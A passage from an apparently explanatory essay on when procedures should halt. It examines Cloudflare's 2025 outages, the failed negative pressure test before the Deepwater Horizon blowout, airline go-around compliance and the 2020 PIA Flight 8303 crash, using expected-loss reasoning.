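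Halting on a broken assumption would also have worked. The program should never have sent out more shares than customers had ordered, and another part of Knight's system already had a record that the orders were complete. Comparing incoming and outgoing orders would have caught the error even if nobody knew about the old function. In general, this halt condition is "stop if the state is not one this procedure describes". It can catch faults that nobody predicted, if somebody has defined what is normal. In the database example, a rule that every postcode field must contain a postcode would catch the misplaced surnames. It would also stop the job at the first foreign customer whose postcode has an unfamiliar format.

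Knight's earliest opportunity to stop came from the 97 emails, which referred by name to a function that the company hadn't used for nine years. A rule barring Knight from trading until someone could account for such messages might have prevented the entire loss. Requiring a stop for any unresolved doubt covers the most situations, but it depends heavily on the person applying the rule, who has to read the message, find it odd and be willing to delay the opening.

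### Should doubt mean stop?

The expected-loss rule supports the common advice that the crew should stop when in doubt, provided L is thousands of times larger than C. Someone who can't explain a warning can rarely justify putting the chance of a real hazard below 1 in 10,000. The procedure's authors also never judged the states it leaves out to be safe, so their approval doesn't extend to those states. Halting usually keeps both options open, since the engineer can resume copying records at nine in the morning but can't restore a deleted database.

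A default of stopping when in doubt also requires whoever wants to continue to show that it is safe. People under pressure otherwise tend to demand proof of danger before they will stop, as happened the night before the space shuttle Challenger's last launch in 1986.

Halting can carry serious risks of its own. If a pilot hears an unexplained noise at 150 knots, stopping could kill the passengers. About four in five of the overruns in the FAA's data began with something other than an engine problem, such as a burst tyre, a vibration or a warning light. Waymo's cars also stopped when in doubt during the San Francisco blackout, and blocked fire engines. These cases rule out stopping as a universal default, but they don't weaken the case for it where a safe state is close and easy to reach. Nobody can work out in two seconds on a runway whether doubt means halting, continuing or moving to some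 other state, so the procedure should specify this for each phase.

People also ignore vague triggers. "Stop if anything seems wrong" is hard to follow because something nearly always seems slightly wrong. An engineer who took it literally would halt the work every night, and after a few false halts her colleagues would no longer take her seriously. The instruction also gives her little protection when she does stop, since she can't point to a specific condition that required it.

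Doubt works better as a trigger when the procedure defines it and sets a deadline for resolving it. The database procedure might read: "If the two engineers on duty cannot explain a mismatch within ten minutes, pause the copying and cancel the deletion." The rule still relies on their judgement, but anyone can tell whether the ten minutes are up. The response is also a hold, which does little harm if the doubt turns out to be unfounded.

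### Cloudflare's two outages

Cloudflare already released its software in stages in 2025, but changes to its settings skipped those stages and reached the whole network within seconds. This caused two outages in less than three weeks.

On 18 November, a database change roughly doubled the size of a file that Cloudflare uses to detect automated visitors. According to Cloudflare (2025), the file normally listed about 60 traits and the software had a limit of 200. When the file exceeded the limit, the software crashed, and visitors to many websites saw error pages. The software had detected the bad file, but nobody had given it a safe state to fall back on.

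Staff first suspected an attack. The network kept recovering and failing again because the system produced a new file every five minutes, and only some of the files were bad. By coincidence, the company's status page, which runs on separate equipment, also went down. Staff stopped distributing new files at 14:24, nearly three hours after the first errors, and most traffic recovered within minutes after they restored an old one. A rule to restore the last working settings before finding the cause could have shortened the outage considerably.

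On 5 December, Cloudflare staff were gradually releasing a change to protect customers from a newly disclosed security flaw, but an internal testing tool didn't support the change. They disabled the tool with a kill switch, which acted on the whole network at once. Cloudflare (2025) explains that they followed a well-defined procedure that had worked several times before, but nobody had used the switch on this type of rule. Using it exposed a programming error that had gone unnoticed for years. For about 25 minutes, the error affected websites that account for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic.

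A halt condition based on a broken assumption would have helped here. The procedure could have told staff to stop, or to try the switch on one server first, before using it on a new type of rule. Staff could also have responded faster. Automatic alerts went off within three minutes, but staff took another 21 minutes to reverse the change. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cloudflare’s latest outage proves dangers of global configuration changes (again)* (2025) points out that the change had seemed innocent. That is a good reason to send every change through the stages, since staff can't reliably pick out the dangerous ones.

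After the second outage, Cloudflare froze all changes to its network until it had better ways to limit and reverse them. In the May 2026 article, Cloudflare reports that most changes to settings now roll out in stages, with automatic rollback. If the software receives a file it can't read, it keeps using the last good one. If there isn't one, it either lets traffic through or blocks it, depending on which the engineers judged less harmful for that product. The software that detects automated visitors lets traffic through. A new internal rule also requires every service to check that the systems it depends on are in an expected state before it processes anything.

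These changes are a sensible answer to the objection that halts are risky. If a new file may be faulty, the software rejects it and keeps serving websites, so Cloudflare halts the change without halting the operation. Slower releases do give attackers more time, which matters because both outages began with security updates meant to keep ahead of them. However, Cloudflare argues that it rarely needs to change its whole network almost instantly.

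The company also says the new system would have caught November's fault before it affected more than a small percentage of traffic. No outside test confirms this, but it is plausible because that file crashed the software as soon as it arrived. A fault that took a week to appear could still pass every stage.

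## Hold points and failed tests: the Macondo well

A hold point is a step where work must stop until it has passed a stated test. The boundary between two stages of a Cloudflare release is a hold point. Work stops there even when there is no sign of trouble and continues only if there is evidence that it is safe, so missing or confusing evidence is a reason not to continue.

A written hold point specifies the test, the passing result, and what to do on any other result. In the database example, the script could stop just before it switches the website and continue only if the two record counts are equal. On any other result, the engineer puts the operation in its safe state and calls the head of the data team. "Any other result" has to include readings that nobody understands. If the procedure covers only a pass and a clear failure, people who want to get on with the job can argue that a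 confusing reading counts as a pass.

The procedure also has to limit retests. Suppose a test wrongly passes a faulty system 10% of the time. If staff may repeat it until they get a pass, and the results are independent, allowing three tries raises the chance of a wrong pass to 27% (1 − 0.9^3). Staff should therefore find out why the test failed before they run it again.

On 20 April 2010, the crew of the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, reached a hold point that required a test. They had no written definition of a passing result and no instructions for what to do if the test failed. They ran the test, got readings that showed the well was leaking, and carried on. The well blew out that night. The explosion and fire killed 11 people and injured 17, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016). The account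 below mostly follows the *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011), written by lawyers who investigated the accident for the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which President Obama had appointed.

### What a negative pressure test does

BP was in charge of the Macondo well. Transocean owned the rig and employed its drilling crew. By 20 April the crew had finished drilling, and the rig was due to seal the well and leave. Another rig would come later to prepare the well for production. A third company, Halliburton, had pumped cement into the bottom of the well to keep out the oil and gas in the surrounding rock.

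During drilling, heavy mud fills the well and the riser, the wide pipe that connects the seabed to the rig. The weight of the mud holds back the oil and gas. Before the rig leaves, the crew replaces much of this mud with seawater, which is lighter. The pressure at the bottom of a column of liquid, in pounds per square inch (psi), is 0.052 times its density in pounds per gallon times its height in feet. The mud weighed about 14 pounds per gallon and the seawater 8.6. Replacing the mud down to 8,367 feet below the sea surface, as BP planned, would reduce the pressure by about 2,350 psi (0.052 × 5.4 × 8,367). The cement would then have to hold back the oil and gas without that pressure.

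A negative pressure test briefly reduces the pressure on the well, while the crew can still restore it. The crew pumps seawater down the drill pipe, a narrow pipe that reaches into the well, until the seawater has pushed the mud up into the riser. They then close a rubber ring around the drill pipe to keep the weight of the mud in the riser off the well. The ring is part of the blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the seabed. Next, they open the drill pipe at the rig until the water stops flowing and the pressure falls to zero, then close it and watch the gauge. If the cement is sound, the gauge stays at zero. If the pressure climbs, or water keeps flowing while the pipe is open, something is entering the well.

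The well had already passed two other pressure tests that day. Both raised the pressure inside the well, but that pressure could not reach the cement at the bottom, which only the negative test checked.

### Instructions without a pass result

*Appendix G*, a set of documents from BSEE, the US offshore safety regulator, reproduces seven versions of the written plans and instructions, the earliest from 12 April. Brian Morel, a BP engineer, sent the last of his notes at 3:36 p.m. on 20 April, about half an hour after the crew began preparing for the test.

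The most detailed version of the procedure came from an engineer at M-I SWACO, the company that handled the drilling mud. It specified how much fluid to pump beforehand, but its instruction for the test itself was just "[c]onduct negative test". According to the National Commission, BP's engineers never wrote down what pressures or volumes of water to expect, what result would count as a pass, or what to do if the test failed. Bob Kaluza, one of BP's two managers on the rig, later admitted, "We didn't talk about what if the negative test fails."

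Such gaps were normal at the time. Neither BP, Transocean nor the wider industry had a standard procedure for the test. At 7:30 that morning the crew had asked John Guide, who led BP's well team from Houston, how to run it, and he had to consult his engineers before answering. BP's managers argued afterwards that the crew knew how to do a negative test and needed no more detail. An experienced crew may well be able to run a familiar test from a three-word instruction, but it doesn't help them deal with an unfamiliar reading.

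### From three o'clock to eight

The crew pumped a buffer fluid called spacer between the seawater and the mud to keep them from mixing. BP had chosen a spacer made of leftover material for plugging cracks in rock. BP believed it could dump the material at sea after using it as spacer in the well, instead of paying to dispose of it as hazardous waste. The commission's investigators found no evidence that anyone in the industry had used or tested such a spacer before. The crew pumped 454 barrels, more than twice the usual amount. All of it should have ended up above the blowout preventer, but some leaked or fell below the preventer, close to the narrow pipes that the crew needed for the test.

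One of those pipes was the kill line, which runs separately from the rig to the blowout preventer. When its valves are open, the kill line and the drill pipe lead into the same space, so their pressures should match. Jimmy Harrell, Transocean's most senior manager on the rig, said in testimony that BSEE reproduces that with seawater in both pipes, either one "would be seeing the same pressure".

When the crew closed the rubber ring shortly before five, the pressure in the drill pipe was about 700 psi too high. Nobody in the drillers' cabin appears to have calculated the correct pressure, so they had nothing to compare the actual pressure with. The table shows what happened next, according to the commission's reconstruction.

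| Approximate time | What the crew did | What happened | What a sound well would have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4:58 p.m. | Opened the drill pipe, then closed it | Pressure fell only to 260 psi, then rose to 1,262 | Fallen to 0 and stayed there |
| 5:26 p.m. | Did the same after tightening the rubber ring | Pressure fell to 0, then rose to 773; about 15 barrels came out | Stayed at 0, after releasing 3 to 5 barrels |
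| 5:53 p.m. | Released the pressure through the kill line, then closed it | Drill pipe fell almost to 0, then rose to 1,400 psi over the next 30 to 40 minutes | Stayed at 0 |
| 7:15 p.m. | Opened the kill line and watched it for 30 minutes | No flow from the kill line; drill pipe still at 1,400 psi | No flow, and 0 psi in both pipes |

After the first attempt, the crew found that the fluid in the riser was dropping because the rubber ring leaked. Harrell told them to tighten it, and the level then held steady. The leak could have explained the earlier readings, but the pressure still came back after the ring was tightened, and the commission concludes that only failed cement could account for this. The final 1,400 psi was roughly what the oil and gas would have produced at the rig if there had been no cement at the bottom of the well.

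By now the readings worried people. Jason Anderson, who supervised Transocean's drillers on the night shift, reportedly told the BP managers that he had seen this many times and that it was a "bladder effect". On this theory, the heavy mud in the riser pressed down on the rubber ring, and the ring passed the pressure on to the well below. Every industry expert the investigators consulted said that no such effect exists. Even if it did, it couldn't explain why the pressure kept returning, because opening the pipe would have released any pressure the ring had squeezed into the well.

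What people said in that discussion is uncertain. The accounts come from three BP employees, and two of those accounts are known only from notes that BP's investigators took. Anderson and the driller, Dewey Revette, died in the explosion. Transocean has challenged the BP accounts. The commission's investigators found that the accounts agreed with each other and that no other evidence contradicted them, but all three witnesses worked for BP, which was in dispute with Transocean over the blame.

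Don Vidrine, the BP manager who was taking over from Kaluza for the night, kept bringing up the 1,400 psi on the drill pipe. By his own account, he talked about it for so long that the crew found it "humorous". He insisted on another test through the kill line, where BP's permit application had placed the test. Less than a barrel of water came out, and then nothing for half an hour. The group took this as a pass, although the pressure on the drill pipe had not changed.

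Something had probably blocked the kill line. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board considers spacer the likely cause. The National Commission also lists a valve closed by mistake, leftover mud and solid gas hydrates, and thinks the exact reason may never be known. The retest was much weaker than the tests it replaced, because a blocked pipe would show no flow however badly the well leaked. The 27% figure above is based on each retest being as good as the last, which was not the case here.

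### The accepted test and the explosion

At 8:02 p.m. the crew began replacing the mud in the riser with seawater. At first enough mud remained to hold back the oil and gas. Transocean later estimated that this was no longer true by 8:50, and BP's modelling put the time at 8:52. So for about 50 minutes, the crew could have stopped while the mud still controlled the well.

At 9:01 the pressure in the drill pipe began to rise when it should have been falling. The crew stopped the pumps at 9:08 for a planned check of the returning fluid, and over the next six minutes the pressure rose by about 250 psi with the pumps off. Apparently nobody noticed. At 9:30 the crew noticed that the drill pipe and the kill line showed different pressures, and they stopped the pumps again to find out why. They had at least ten minutes before mud reached the rig floor, but they seem not to have made the most basic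 check, looking for fluid flowing out of the well. Mud burst onto the rig between 9:40 and 9:43. Anderson closed the rubber ring in the blowout preventer at 9:41, but by then gas was probably in the riser above it. The first explosion came at 9:49.

Revette and three others on duty that night had dealt with a leak in the same well on 8 March, during drilling. The signs took half an hour to become clear enough, but the crew then stopped the pumps, checked for flow and closed the well. In a note on lessons from the leak, BP told its staff in the Gulf to "be prepared to have some false alarms and not be afraid of it". The men therefore knew how to respond to a leak, but in April they believed that a test had just shown the well to be sealed. They also had less reason to expect trouble at this stage, since a 2001 study of 48 such leaks in deep water in the Gulf found only one that occurred while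 a well was being abandoned. Even so, the comparison suggests that wrongly passing a test can leave people less alert than having no test.

### Who could have stopped

By industry practice, the final decision belonged to BP's well site leaders, its managers on the rig. Kaluza spent much of the preparation in his office working on a later job and missed several of the early anomalies. Neither he nor Vidrine worked out beforehand what the gauges should show. Both described a successful test by whether there was flow, without mentioning pressure. Kaluza reasoned that if Anderson had seen the bladder effect so often, it must be real. A week after the accident, Kaluza still called the results "rock solid". The commission faults both men for deferring to an explanation they hadn't fully understood or tested.

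Transocean's crew ran the test and already had the authority to stop work over a safety concern, so the stop-work rules adopted after the accident would not have given them any new authority. According to the BP accounts, they argued for continuing. Daun Winslow, a visiting Transocean executive, had noticed around shift change that the drilling team was confused, and asked Harrell and another senior colleague, Randy Ezell, to stay and help. Ezell said he left before the pressure reached 1,400 psi.

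Transocean argued that its men were tradesmen, not engineers, and couldn't be expected to interpret such complex results. It acknowledged that it didn't train them in negative tests. The commission finds this defence inconsistent, because Transocean expected the same men to recognise oil and gas entering a well during drilling, and a negative test involves looking for the same signs under simpler conditions. This is a fair criticism of the company, but less clearly of the crew, who had learned the test only by doing it.

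Engineers in BP's Houston offices could see much of the rig's data live, but nobody there monitored it for leaks. BP did not require the well site leaders to get approval from shore before moving on, and no one on the rig appears to have asked for advice. Guide said later that, given those readings, he would have expected a call. At 8:52 p.m. Vidrine did speak by phone to Mark Hafle, a senior BP drilling engineer who had the well's data on his screen. Vidrine told him that there had been problems with the test but that the team on the rig had resolved them, and he may have mentioned the 1,400 psi. The investigators found no sign that BP's onshore staff discussed the test further. According to BP's modelling, the mud stopped holding back the oil and gas at 8:52 p.m. as well.

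BP's and Transocean's investigations disagreed about some of the facts as well as the blame. BP calculated that the crew had pushed all the spacer above the blowout preventer, with 12 feet to spare, before the test began, while Transocean calculated that some had stayed below. Transocean also said that its crew relied on BP for the final assessment of the readings, and that the crew might have been more alert if BP had told them how risky the cement job was. The commission doubts that such a warning would have kept them alert once the test seemed to have succeeded. Both companies now accept that 1,400 psi on the drill pipe meant the well had failed the test.

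The investigators believe the men on the rig decided as a group, and that their wish to agree probably obscured who was responsible for what. Kaluza trusted the crew's experience, while the crew, according to Transocean, relied on BP's judgement. So each side could take the other's acceptance as evidence that the well was sound, although neither had any evidence of its own.

### The Sedco 711

Four months earlier, on 23 December 2009, another Transocean rig, the Sedco 711, had come close to a blowout in the North Sea. Its crew had just completed a successful negative pressure test. They were replacing mud with seawater, and had set up the pumping in a way that made it hard to compare the fluid going in with the fluid coming out. A valve that had passed its test then failed, and oil and gas came up the well, onto the rig floor and into the sea. The National Commission recounts that the crew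 had attributed the early signs to other work on the rig. An investigation found that the successful test had "blinkered" them.

On the Sedco 711 in the North Sea, the valve seems to have held during the test and failed later, so even a perfect pass criterion would not have caught the fault. The Macondo well never passed its test. Knowing about the Sedco 711 incident might therefore not have helped the Deepwater Horizon crew much at six o'clock, when they were arguing about the bladder effect, but it could have helped them after nine, when they trusted the test and the pressure was climbing.

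Transocean held two conference calls about the incident and sent an advisory only to its North Sea staff. It also posted a shorter notice that the whole fleet could read, but did not tell crews it was there. The investigators found no evidence that anyone connected with the Deepwater Horizon knew about the incident before the blowout.

### What US rules now require

In April 2010, US rules didn't require a negative pressure test. BP had included one in its permit application, but the wording was so unclear that people later disagreed about when the test was due. The regulator approved the application in less than 90 minutes. An October 2010 rule, printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), made the test compulsory on all wells and required companies to submit their test procedures and pass criteria for approval.

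The rules have changed since then. As of July 2026, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Oil and Gas and Sulphur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2011) requires negative tests on all wells with a blowout preventer on the seabed, and on some others. A company must still get its test procedures and success criteria approved, and must now seek approval if it changes them. It must have two barriers in place before the test starts. Before it replaces heavy mud with a fluid too light to hold back the oil and gas, it must get approval for a step-by-step written plan, including how the crew will monitor the fluid entering and leaving the well.

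Several of these rules address what went wrong at Macondo. BP changed its plan for leaving the well at least four times in the last nine days, largely by email and conversation, and chose not to tell the regulator about the final change to the test. The cement at the bottom of the well was the only physical barrier during the final pumping, apart from the blowout preventer, which somebody had to close in time.

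The present rules also require the company to investigate the cause immediately if a test shows any indication of failure, such as a build-up of pressure or a flow of fluid. If the investigation confirms that the test failed, the company must correct the problem, notify the regulator's district manager at once and get approval for the retest. It may not resume operations until it has a satisfactory pressure test.

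The weakness is that the company investigates itself, and its duty to notify the regulator depends on what it finds. The group on the Deepwater Horizon also discussed the 1,400 psi at length and decided that it was not a failure. A crew that reached the same conclusion today could believe it had nothing to report. The approved criteria make that conclusion harder to reach, because the crew would have to pass a result that is a failure under those criteria. The rules could require a call to the regulator about every reading outside the criteria, before anyone has settled on a cause. The regulator would then receive more calls about faulty gauges, but that seems a minor drawback.

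### Would a written pass result have been enough?

If BP's instructions had defined a pass as 30 minutes with no flow from any open pipe and no rise in pressure in any closed one, the well would have failed three times before seven o'clock. Vidrine, who was uneasy about the reading, could have cited that rule.

A poorly worded criterion could have made things worse. The well would have passed a criterion of "no flow from the kill line for 30 minutes", which sounds sensible and fits BP's permit application. A better criterion covers every gauge connected to the well and counts a disagreement between any two as a failure, so that a blocked pipe cannot produce a pass. It also includes expected figures, calculated in advance. At about half past five the crew drew off some 15 barrels when they should have seen no more than five, but nobody had calculated that limit.

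Even with a written criterion, the crew might have explained away a clear failure. Anyone who believed in the bladder effect could have decided that whoever wrote the criterion hadn't heard of it. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board sees evidence of confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new information as support for what one already believes. A written number does not prevent that. People on the rig also did not always follow the instructions they had. BP's procedures placed the test on the kill line, but the crew began with the drill pipe.

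Instructions for a failed test would probably have helped more. They could have required the crew to leave the mud in the riser, flush the spacer out of the well, send the readings to an engineer onshore and wait for that engineer's approval before continuing. The engineer would have seen 1,400 psi in one pipe and zero in the other without having spent the evening looking for an innocent explanation. Hafle's call shows how such a check can fail. Vidrine told him about the problem almost an hour after the crew had moved on, and described it as solved. The crew therefore has to request approval before the next step, and should send the readings themselves, not just their conclusion. Every outside expert who later examined the bladder effect rejected it, but nobody can know whether Guide or Hafle would have done so that night.

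Waiting for an answer would have cost little compared with the possible loss. In a 2009 risk assessment, BP estimated that losing control of a well would cost $1 billion to $5 billion. If a day's delay cost $1 million, which is a guess, waiting is the better choice under the expected-loss rule once the chance of a leak exceeds a threshold between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 1,000, depending on which end of BP's range is used, even before counting deaths. Someone who was 99% sure of the bladder effect should therefore still have kept the mud in the riser.

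## The go-around: a required halt that pilots seldom make

Unlike the Deepwater Horizon crew, airline pilots have a written definition of a passing test. For every approach to land, it sets numerical limits, the height at which pilots check them, and the required response if the approach fails. Yet about 97% of crews land anyway when an approach fails the check.

### The stabilised approach

An airliner coming in to land should descend on a steady path, usually sloping about 3°, at a nearly constant speed with its wheels and flaps down. Pilots call this a stabilised approach. By a set height, the aircraft must be within limits on its speed, descent rate, path and configuration (the position of the wheels and flaps). If it is outside any limit at or below that height, the pilots must go around, climbing away to try again. *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis,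 2017) reviews guidance from the independent Flight Safety Foundation that sets the height at 1,000 feet above the ground in cloud and 500 feet in clear weather.

An aircraft that arrives too high or too fast may touch down far along the runway and have too little of it left to stop. Without set limits, pilots would have to judge each case in the last minute of the flight, while concentrating on the landing. Unlike a rejected take-off, which pilots must begin by V1, a go-around remains possible until they deploy reverse thrust on the runway.

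### About 3 in 100

The Flight Safety Foundation set up its project in 2011 to find out why pilots so rarely follow this rule. According to the studies that Blajev and Curtis collected, 3.5% to 4% of approaches are unstable, and crews land anyway in 95% to 97% of those. When it released the report, the foundation used round figures, with 4% of approaches unstable and about 3% of those ending in a go-around. At those rates, an airline with 1,000 landings a day has 40 unstable approaches and makes about one go-around when its rules require 40.

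The 3% figure is getting old. It comes from analyses that predate the 2017 report, though Albright's *Go-Around Decision-Making*, an article about a 2021 industry briefing, still quotes it. The figure also depends on what counts as unstable. An FAA data-sharing programme counts only approaches that break more than two limits, whereas most airlines require a go-around for breaking just one. Most organisations that track compliance and spoke off the record to Blajev and Curtis gave figures of 3% to 5% that had barely changed for years, but a couple of airlines put theirs close to 100%. The near-100% figures are unverified, but they are a reason to doubt that low compliance is inevitable.

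About 65% of accidents happen during approach and landing. A foundation study of 16 years of runway excursions, in which an aircraft runs off the side or end of the runway, concluded that going around would have prevented 83% of them. From these two figures, Blajev and Curtis estimate that go-arounds could prevent 54% of all accidents. The estimate is probably too high, because it relies on hindsight and assumes that every go-around would have ended safely.

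### How pilots explained their decisions

The foundation commissioned a research firm, the Presage Group, to survey pilots online, and 2,340 completed the survey. Each described either their last go-around or the last time they landed from an unstable approach. About half had done both in the previous five years, and the researchers chose at random which event those pilots would describe. The random choice makes it less likely that differences between the two sets of answers simply reflect different kinds of pilot.

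Among these pilots, those who described a landing rated the instability, on average, 2.4 out of 6 for how risky and unmanageable it was, while those who described a go-around rated it 4.2. The pilots who landed named their own experience as the strongest influence on the decision. They said that pressure from the company or from controllers mattered little, and pressure from colleagues somewhat more. Fewer than half said that the crew had discussed going around.

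Pilots who had landed already knew how the landing turned out when they rated the risk, a weakness in these answers that the random choice can't remove. Even so, they hardly defended their decision to land. When asked whether it was the right decision, they averaged 3.5 out of 6, compared with 5.7 for the pilots who went around.

Of the pilots describing a go-around, 56% recalled somebody prompting the crew to make one, compared with 13% of those describing a landing. The comparison is partly circular, since a go-around usually starts with somebody calling for it. But the difference fits another finding, that the pilots who landed were more likely to feel uncomfortable challenging a colleague or being challenged.

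Fewer than half of the pilots who landed believed that their airline reprimanded crews for not going around. A second survey, of 128 airline managers, found that most didn't know how often their own crews complied. Those who gave a figure estimated 34% on average for their own crews and 20% for the industry. Few managers completed the survey, and Blajev and Curtis suspect that those who did were more concerned about the problem than most.

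### Are the limits too strict, or the pilots too lax?

Nearly all crews continue the approach, and nearly all of them land safely. The limits may be too strict, in which case airlines should revise them so that pilots will follow them. Or discipline may have failed, and the safe landings are hiding the risk.

Unstable approaches appear to be riskier than stable ones, even though most end in safe landings. In the foundation's study, 48% of landing excursions followed an unstable approach. If only 4% of approaches are unstable, an unstable approach is about 22 times as likely as a stable one to end with the aircraft off the runway (48/4 divided by 52/96). The figure is rough because the two percentages come from different data, and because gusty wind can both upset an approach and make the landing harder, but the difference is too large to dismiss. Pilots are unlikely to notice it from experience,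 because excursions are rare even after unstable approaches.

A stronger argument for looser limits is that going around has its own dangers. Crews report that about one go-around in ten has a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding one of the aircraft's performance limits. If the airline with 1,000 landings a day followed its rules exactly, it would make 40 go-arounds a day for unstable approaches, and about four would have a potentially hazardous outcome. The project also reviewed 64 go-arounds from accident and incident reports and judged that 43 had carried a risk of losing control, hitting the ground or colliding with another aircraft. The reviewers did not pick these cases at random, so they show what can go wrong but not how often.

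In the expected-loss rule, the danger of the go-around is part of *C*, the loss from halting. *C* could well exceed the risk of landing for an aircraft slightly too fast above a long, dry runway, but it almost certainly doesn't for one far too fast above a short, wet runway. A single set of limits doesn't distinguish between these cases. However, the one-in-ten figure describes pilots who rarely go around, and they would probably do it better with more practice. They would also have more reason to avoid unstable approaches if they expected to have to abandon them.

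The advocates of looser limits also say pilots find the present ones unrealistic. Asked in the survey for their own criteria, pilots said the aircraft should be on the right path by about 800 feet, and that they could correct its speed and descent rate until about 500. Blajev and Curtis's figures only weakly support their conclusion that pilots who land from unstable approaches don't believe in their companies' criteria. The pilots who landed averaged 4.2 out of 6 for agreement with company policy, which is more agreement than disagreement, and in the randomly assigned groups they scored almost the same as the pilots who went around. Many pilots seem to accept the rule in general but make an exception for the approach they are flying.

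Airlines also make exceptions when they review flights. Many of the programmes that check recorded flight data flag an approach only if it breaks two or more limits, and some give only a low-level alert until it breaks three. An airline that tells its crews to go around for one broken limit may never look at the landings where crews broke one and continued. Blajev and Curtis ask why crews should worry about deviations that their managers don't want to hear about. They call the result the "normalization of deviance", in which breaking a rule gradually becomes normal practice because nothing bad has followed.

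Their proposals combine ideas from both sides. They would drop criteria that catch only very low-risk approaches, and set separate heights for being on the right path, for having the speed under control and for deciding whether to go around. A go-around would still be possible after the last of these checks, because about half of landing excursions follow approaches that were stable until the landing. They also note that the foundation's older guidance lets pilots who circle to reach a runway line up as low as 300 feet, so a pilot still off the path at 400 feet on a straight approach may reasonably question the danger.

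They would also let crews adjust some limits within set bounds. For example, a company might require a go-around if the aircraft hasn't touched down within seven seconds of crossing the start of the runway. Before starting their descent, the two pilots could agree to extend this to ten seconds for a long, dry runway, but the limit would stay at seven for a short, slippery one. The crew would still choose the limit before knowing whether they would need to break it, which keeps the main advantage of writing it down.

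In return, airlines would set targets for compliance and follow up every landing from an unstable approach, without punishing the crew. Reviewers wanted an operational trial before the foundation formally adopted the new heights. This was sensible because nobody had shown that pilots who ignore a limit at 1,000 feet would obey one at 500 feet.

Changing the limits without enforcing them seems unlikely to work, because pilots may stop respecting the new limits as they did the old ones. But strictly enforcing the present limits would make many crews go around when they were in little danger. A few looser limits that airlines always enforce are therefore the most promising option. The worst approaches, such as the one at Karachi in 2020, would exceed the limits under any of these schemes.

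### Flight 8303

On 22 May 2020, a Pakistan International Airlines A320 flew from Lahore to Karachi with 99 people on board. The account below follows *Accident of Pakistan International Airlines Flight PIA 8303* (Aircraft Accident Investigation Board of Pakistan, 2023).

The pilots spent much of the descent talking about other things and did not hold the required approach briefing. They had not deleted a holding pattern from the route in the flight computer, so the computer planned the descent as if the aircraft had 38 nautical miles left to fly instead of 15. At 15 miles from the runway, the aircraft was above 9,000 feet, when it should have been at about 3,000. The captain asked, "What has happened?" and told the first officer to remove the hold.

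They then tried to lose the extra height while flying straight towards the runway. They extended the speed brakes, panels on the wings that add drag, and lowered the wheels. The nose dropped to almost 14° below the horizon, which made the autopilots disconnect, and the descent rate reached 7,400 feet a minute. The ground proximity system, which gives spoken alerts when an aircraft is dangerously close to the ground, gave one "sink rate" alert and two "pull up" warnings. A "pull up" warning requires pilots to climb immediately. The first officer, who was flying, raised the nose, but the crew continued the approach. Within seconds, one of the pilots retracted the wheels and the speed brakes, and neither pilot mentioned it.

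The manufacturer's criteria for a stabilised approach included checks at 1,000 feet in cloud and 500 feet in clear weather. The aircraft failed both by a wide margin.

| | At 1,000 feet | At 500 feet | Normal value | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed (knots) | 220 | 220 | 135 | 145 |
| Descent rate (feet a minute) | 1,800 | 2,000 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Nose angle | 5° down | 5.6° down | 2° up | 2.5° down |
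| Angle above the correct path | Over 0.8° | Over 0.8° | 0° | 0.2° |
| Wheels | Up | Up | Down | Down |

Neither pilot called the approach unstable. At about 750 feet, a red warning showed that the wheels were not down. It used the same repeating chime as the overspeed warning, which was already sounding because the aircraft was too fast for its flap setting. "Cancel it," the captain said, and one of the pilots silenced the chime. Three seconds later the chime resumed, this time for the wheels, and they silenced it again. The written messages stayed on the screen. Between 440 feet and the runway, the ground proximity system gave another 13 alerts, including two more calls to pull up.

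The aircraft touched down on its engines, about 4,500 feet along the runway. The captain pushed his control stick forward to stay on the ground while the first officer pulled his back. About 15 seconds later, the first officer called for them to take off again, and they did. By then they had selected reverse thrust, after which pilots must not go around, and contact with the runway had damaged both engines. The engines lost their oil and failed, and the aircraft crashed into a residential area 1,340 metres short of the runway. The crash killed 97 of the 99 people on board and one person on the ground.

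Airbus calculated that if the wheels had been down, the aircraft could probably have stopped on the runway with full braking and reverse thrust. The approach would then have been one of the 97% of unstable approaches that end in a landing, and perhaps nobody would have examined it. The airline analysed data from fewer than 5% of its flights, and from only 6 of the 289 that this captain had flown in the previous year. When it reviewed the rest of his flights after the accident, it found repeated warnings for approaches that were too high, too fast or too steep. He had continued several unstable approaches and had made no go-arounds.

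### Who could have insisted?

The approach controller saw the problem early. He asked whether the crew had enough distance left to descend, reminded them how close they were, and then said, "Sir, orbit is available if you want". An orbit, a full circle flown to lose height, would have solved the problem in a few minutes. The first officer replied that they were comfortable and could make it. The controller then twice told them to turn left, away from the runway, and both times the first officer answered that they were established on the approach. The first officer also gave an altitude lower than the real one twice during these exchanges.

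Twenty seconds after the second instruction to turn away, the controller cleared the flight to land. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Board of Pakistan states that he followed the controllers' manual. But he had gone from a question to an offer to an instruction, and then permitted what he had just told the crew not to do. "I was telling him to discontinue," he said to a colleague in the control tower after the aircraft had struck the runway. Refusing the clearance would have made that instruction much plainer, although this captain might have landed regardless, since a controller has no means of stopping an aircraft.

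The first officer was in a better position, since he was at the controls until less than a minute before touchdown. Nine seconds before the 1,000-foot check, he asked, "Should we do the Orbit?" The captain said no and told him to leave it. The captain then took over the controls, and neither pilot announced the change. The investigators think the first officer had most probably retracted the wheels and speed brakes. That would make sense if he was preparing to break off the approach, and it could mean the captain didn't know the wheels were up.

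The Friday Times' *2020 PIA Crash In Karachi Was Due To Pilot Error* reports that the investigators faulted the first officer for not challenging the captain on the aircraft's path. The first officer did suggest an alternative, but as a question, which the captain could dismiss in two words. Calling out "unstable" and the speed would have been harder to dismiss, because it would have invoked a rule both men were supposed to follow.

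AeroInside's *PIA A320 at Karachi on May 22nd 2020, impacted residential area* lists the crew's disregard of procedures and instructions and poor communication between controllers and crew among the primary causes of the crash. The tower controller saw sparks as the aircraft scraped along the runway. He told the approach controller by landline that the wheels had not been down, but neither told the pilots, who were asking for directions to make another approach. The investigators could not establish whether a safe landing was still possible by then.

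### Systems that call for a go-around

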